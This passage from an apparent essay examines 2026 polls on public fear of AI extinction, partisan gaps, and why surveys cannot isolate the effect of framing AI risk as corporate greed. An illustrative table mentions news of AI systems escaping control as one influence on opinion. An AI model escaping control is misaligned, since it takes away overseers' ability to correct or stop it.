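Axios suggests that anxiety about entry-level jobs among younger voters, who lean left, may also contribute. The figures offer little support for this. In the Harris poll, 42% of Gen Z respondents thought AI would harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, only five points more than among baby boomers. Forty per cent of Democrats expected AI to harm their own careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. Gaps of that size could explain some of the political difference, but probably not most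 of a 19-point rise.

The explanations can also be true together. Opposition to Trump could make liberals willing to listen to a warning about his allies in the technology industry, and they could then learn from a story about greed what those allies were doing wrong. In that case the frame would be helping, but only while those people were allied with Trump.

In Politico's poll, however, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters. The two groups were equally likely to say that destruction was almost certain. They disagreed more about what to do. Harris voters favored a pause over continuing by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters favored it by only 44% to 40%. Evidently not all of the president's supporters had adopted his opinion, and a campaigner who treated fear of extinction as a liberal cause would be ignoring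 well over half of them.

YouGov's figures don't show whether attacking corporations has put conservatives off. Their concern fell by only one point in three years, but without those attacks, the incidents and faster progress of 2026 might have made conservatives more worried too.

### Why the polls cannot isolate the frame

That last problem affects every number from September. To measure the frame's effect, we would need to know what the same people would have believed if they had heard about the danger but not the money. No poll can show this, because by the time pollsters asked, the same news stories covered both.

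The difficulty is easiest to see with invented figures. Imagine that a pollster had asked an identical question in August and late September, and that concern about extinction had risen from 45% to 55%. At least four things could have contributed, and each of these histories produces the same ten points:

| Possible influence | History A | History B | History C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders warned of extinction | +12 | +4 | +7 |
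| Critics accused companies of risking lives for profit | +4 | 0 | −3 |
| Critics called the warnings marketing | −6 | −1 | 0 |
| Other news, such as AI systems escaping control | 0 | +7 | +6 |
| Total change | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The profit-versus-humanity frame helps in the first history, has no effect in the second and does harm in the third. Surveying more people wouldn't help to choose between them, because even a million respondents would only make the ten points more precise and leave the rows above it just as uncertain.

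Comparing people who saw Coxon's post with people who didn't would introduce selection bias. The post spread on X, where users see what they and their friends already follow, so those who saw it were probably already more interested in AI, and perhaps more worried about it. They were also more likely to see the replies calling it a publicity stunt.

Questioning the same people repeatedly would help, because a pollster who finds the same total in two separate samples can't tell whether nobody changed their mind or large numbers did so in opposite directions. The frame might persuade some newcomers and put off just as many others, and every poll in the table would then show no effect. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of mostly the same people, one of 1,330 American adults in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241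 taking part in both.

A third round of interviews in late September could have identified who became more worried and who became less worried. The researchers could also have asked each of these people whether they thought the warnings were sincere. But someone who first dismissed the danger as nonsense might then have concluded that the people warning about it were selling something. In an interview after the event, that person would look just like someone who dismissed the danger because they already suspected the warnings were insincere.
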